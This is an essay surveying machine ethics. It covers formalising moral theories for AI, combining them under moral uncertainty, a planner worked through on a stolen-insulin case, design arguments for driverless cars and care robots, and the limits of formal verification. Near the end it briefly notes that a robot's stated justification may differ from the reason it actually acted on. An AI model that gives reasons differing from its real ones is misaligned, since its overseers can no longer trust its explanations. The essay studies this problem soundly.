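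Hooker and Kim would replace the intuitions with a test of consistency. Someone who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it must suppose that everyone with the same reasons does the same. Shops would then lock up their watches and he could not get away with it, so his reasons are inconsistent with that supposition. A programmer can express this test in formal logic. But the test comes from Kantian ethics, so an engineer who adopts it builds in one theory's account of what ultimately makes an act right or wrong.

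### Switching between theories and combining them

*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) presents a format for storing moral theories so that a machine can load whichever one its owner holds. In one example, a runaway train will kill five people unless an automatic system diverts it towards one worker. In the paper's analysis, a utilitarian system diverts the train because fewer people die. An egoist system acting for the train company also diverts it, because five deaths would bring the company worse publicity than one. Kantian and divine-command systems do not divert it. The format makes it easy to change theories, but the worker has no say in which one the company loads.

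*A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, by Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, presents several proposals. Nallur suggests that a machine should use whichever principle the people immediately affected prefer. His example is a robot with a camera that lets carers "visit" elderly people remotely. A carer may want to see into the bedroom while the patient expects privacy. Both are affected, so if they prefer different principles, someone still has to decide whose preference counts.

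Another approach is to combine the theories. The machine scores every option under each theory, multiplies each score by its *credence* in that theory (how likely it takes the theory to be true), and picks the option with the highest total. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, trained three models on examples meant to represent utilitarianism, duties and virtues, and gave them equal weight. The combination matched common-sense verdicts 82.3 per cent of the time, compared with 71.5 to 77.1 per cent for the single models. They did not test it on dilemmas. The three doctoral students in philosophy who evaluated it all thought it would not help experts, and two thought it would not help anyone else either, because it gave no reasons.

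Since the theories have no common unit, the method divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation. When there are only two options and the standard deviation comes from those two scores, scores of *a* and *b* have a standard deviation of |*a* − *b*|/2, so they are always 2 apart after division. A theory on which one option is a catastrophe then has no more influence than a theory on which that option is slightly worse than the other, and the procedure amounts to a vote weighted by credence.

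*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting system by Ecoffet and Lehman that gives each theory a limited number of votes to use over a series of decisions. A theory could then save its votes for the cases that matter most by its standards. *Accounting for Context* (2026) examines how the credences in the theories might vary with the situation, which would change the combined verdict.

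There are also several ways to act under moral uncertainty. *MET* (2026) gives a language model options that include committing to the most defensible theory, maximising expected value and avoiding the most harmful outcome. These methods can recommend different acts, so an engineer who is unsure which theory to install may also be unsure which method to use.

### A planner for moral uncertainty

Kolker and colleagues combine moral theories without assigning credences to them. They adapt *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which people imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. A bad outcome counts against the decision only if another choice looked better at the time.

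In their example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin. He can wait for a delivery or steal some from his neighbour, Carla. In the simplest version, the delivery comes in two hours and Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin at once, the probabilities are 0.6 that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies and 0.1 that both die.

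Suppose the planner holds two theories. One counts each death as −10, and the other forbids any theft. On the welfare theory, the expected value of waiting is 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4. The expected value of stealing is 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5. The planner then asks two questions about each outcome of a plan, using one theory at a time:

1. Could another plan have led to a better outcome?
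2. Did that other plan also have better prospects when Hal made his choice?

If both answers are yes, the outcome counts against the plan. A plan's *non-acceptability* is the sum, over the theories, of the probability that it ends in such an outcome. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest total.

If Hal waits and dies, his death counts against waiting under the welfare theory, because stealing might have saved him and had better prospects. Waiting therefore scores 0.84. If he steals, nothing counts against him under the welfare theory, even if both of them die, because waiting had worse prospects. But every outcome of stealing involves a theft he could have avoided, so the ban on theft adds 1. Of these two plans, the planner would choose waiting.

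The people responsible for the system can also rank the theories, so that a lower-ranked theory cannot count against a plan that is better under a higher-ranked one. If welfare ranks first, stealing scores 0 and Hal steals. If the ban ranks first, waiting scores 0 and he waits.

This procedure accounts for how likely a regrettable outcome is but largely ignores how bad it is. If waiting endangered a thousand people instead of Hal, with the same probabilities, waiting would still score 0.84 and beat a certain theft, provided the theories ranked equally. Few people would accept that result, whichever theory they hold.

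Kolker and colleagues ran experiments on a longer version. The delivery is 200 minutes away, Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each ten minutes he goes without insulin, and he may be arrested on his way to Carla's house. Separate theories now represent Hal's welfare and Carla's. The planner first discards a plan if another is at least as good on every consideration and better on at least one. It then compares the remaining plans.

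| Theories and their ranking | Plan chosen | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, ranked equally | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's and a ban on theft, ranked equally | Steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on theft without compensation, both above Carla's welfare | Steal and leave the larger payment | 0.147 |

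Here Hal steals even when the ban on theft ranks equally with the other theories. If he waits, he now has only about a one in ninety million chance of surviving twenty ten-minute periods. The ban also counts only against outcomes in which he actually steals the insulin, and he often dies before he reaches it.

The planner can show which theory counted against which plan and in which outcome, which explains more than a weighted total would. Its reasons come from simplified versions of whole theories, but people supply the ranking, and the planner contains no reason to prefer one ranking to another. It took less than a tenth of a second on Hal's problem, but the number of possible outcomes can grow exponentially with plan length, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the current version only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

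### What a car should do and which theory to install

Kevin Baum suggested at Dagstuhl that engineers might not need to find the correct moral theory. His slides (2016) distinguish the question of what the right thing is for a driverless car to do in a given situation from the question of which moral theory engineers should install in it.

Even a consequentialist might not want cars to follow consequentialism. Suppose two people run into the road without looking, and a car can avoid killing them only by hitting a wall and killing its owner. A consequentialist may think the car should hit the wall. But if nobody would buy such a car, very few would exist, and the result might be worse than if many people bought cars that followed fixed rules or did not deliberate about ethics at all. Consequentialism would then imply that cars should not be programmed to follow it, but this would not make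 it false. Most moral theories already allow that people should not always make decisions by applying the theory's standard of right action, and Baum extends this point to products.

The argument depends on a prediction about buyers, which might no longer hold if a law required all cars to behave the same way. It also relies on consequentialism to choose the design. If a Kantian and a consequentialist recommended different cars, the original disagreement would return.

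But consequentialists and Kantians may agree about how to design a machine more often than about what it should do in a particular case. Suppose a care robot has promised to go to Ruth, but staying with Walter would do slightly more good. An act-consequentialist would think it right for the robot to stay, while a Kantian would think it right to go. But a consequentialist engineer knows that robots are poor at estimating small differences in welfare, and that residents plan their afternoons around what the robot tells them. So the consequentialist and the Kantian both have reason to build a robot that keeps its promises.

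Engineers could design a machine without settling on a moral theory. They could ask what defenders of each main theory would want it to do in each kind of situation, build in the verdicts the defenders share, and have the machine consult a person when they disagree.

### Cases where the theories part

How well this works depends on what happens while the machine waits for an answer. If Walter asks the robot to keep a secret from his son, it can stay silent until a nurse arrives, and little is lost. Two examples that Fisher and colleagues use to illustrate moral reasoning are harder.

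The first comes from Scanlon. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in a television station's transmitter room, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has about an hour left. A utilitarian may say that with enough viewers, their combined disappointment outweighs his pain. A contractualist will probably say that no viewer's complaint compares with his, however many viewers there are. Suppose an automatic system controls the transmitter. If it consults a person, the match and the shocks continue while it waits, which is what the utilitarian recommends.

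In the second case, the runaway train, the five people die if the system that controls the points waits for instructions. Rautenbach and Keet think a Kantian would accept that outcome and a utilitarian would not. So the same policy of consulting a person favours utilitarians at the television station and Kantians on the railway. Engineers can avoid taking sides only where delay does little harm.

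Designers would also have to establish what each theory implies. Rautenbach and Keet's Kantian refuses to divert the train because that would treat the worker as a mere means. But diverting it does not use him, since the five would be just as safe if he were not there, so a Kantian could permit it.

The choice of theories matters too. If egoism counts as a main theory, it could rule out many verdicts that the others share. If Baumann is right that philosophers' arguments over familiar cases have brought their theories closer together, the theories may agree less about the unfamiliar situations that machines create.

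Relying on verdicts that the moral theories share therefore seems a good way to handle most of a care robot's day, but not emergencies in which the theories disagree. Someone has to choose the response to such an emergency in advance and defend it, and the people affected can then dispute the choice.

### What formal verification can prove

Explicit rules also help engineers who must show that a system is safe, because they allow formal verification. A mathematical proof covers every situation that a model of the system describes, including those that no one has tested.

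The bridge robot is simple enough to verify by hand, without running it. When it registers a drowning person, the bridge may be clear, occupied in a way that lets the robot both wait and attempt the rescue, or occupied in a way that doesn't let it do both. The rescue rule remains in force in all three cases, so the robot will permit only actions that can begin a rescue.

The proof doesn't cover cases where the camera misidentifies a drowning man as a log, and it assumes that engineers have correctly listed which movements begin a rescue. It also cannot show that rescue deserves its high rank, because someone could use the same method to prove that a robot always leaves people to drown.

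A trained system usually has no separate rescue rule to reason about, because whatever makes it rescue people is spread across a very large set of numbers and mixed with everything else it has learned. Nobody has a formal definition of a drowning person in terms of pixels, either. Jahn and colleagues argue that safety checks must therefore cover the system's entire behaviour at once, which makes systematic certification intractable. Engineers then have to rely on tests.

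Engineers can recover some certainty by putting a guard around the trained part. They could prove that the therapy assistant never dials a number outside an approved list. Proving that it never reveals a secret would be much harder, because the guard would have to detect secrets in ordinary sentences, and software that can do this is usually trained as well.

Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu think this difficulty is fundamental. In their paper with Nallur, they argue that ethical principles are statements, that machine learning alone cannot express them, and that an ethical machine therefore needs formal logic. This seems too strong, since a trained system might follow a principle reliably even if no part of the system corresponds to a written statement. Their argument better supports the narrower claim that nobody can prove a system obeys a principle without first stating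 the principle precisely.

### Reasoning without a complete code

Fisher and colleagues report that at the end of the Dagstuhl seminar, Kai Spiekermann questioned whether machines need a complete moral code. He observed that people don't have one. They agree about clear cases, such as the importance of avoiding unnecessary suffering, but often have no settled judgment about how to trade one value against another. We still regard them as moral agents because they can reason about their choices and justify them, and perhaps because they can empathise. Spiekermann suggested building machines with these abilities instead of waiting for a complete formal account of morality, which may never arrive.

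This suits engineers who cannot settle which theory is true. A robot could explain to Walter that it is leaving because it made Ruth a promise, listen to his objection that she is asleep, and reconsider. It could do this without a view about what ultimately makes promises binding. It would also have some way to approach situations nobody had listed.

But the ability to reason is harder to check than a code. An inspector can compare a code with agreed verdicts or prove that the robot follows it. No comparable list of correct justifications exists, because several good arguments may support the same act and a fluent argument can support a bad act. The robot's stated reason may also differ from the reason it acted on. Inspectors can test for this by changing the facts of a case, but they can try only some of the changes that might matter.

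Care homes face a similar problem with new nurses, whose moral reasoning nobody can certify in advance. They let a nurse work under supervision and give her more responsibility as colleagues see how she handles difficult cases. The same approach could work for a robot, but a software update might suddenly change how it reasons, and its supervisors would then have to start again.
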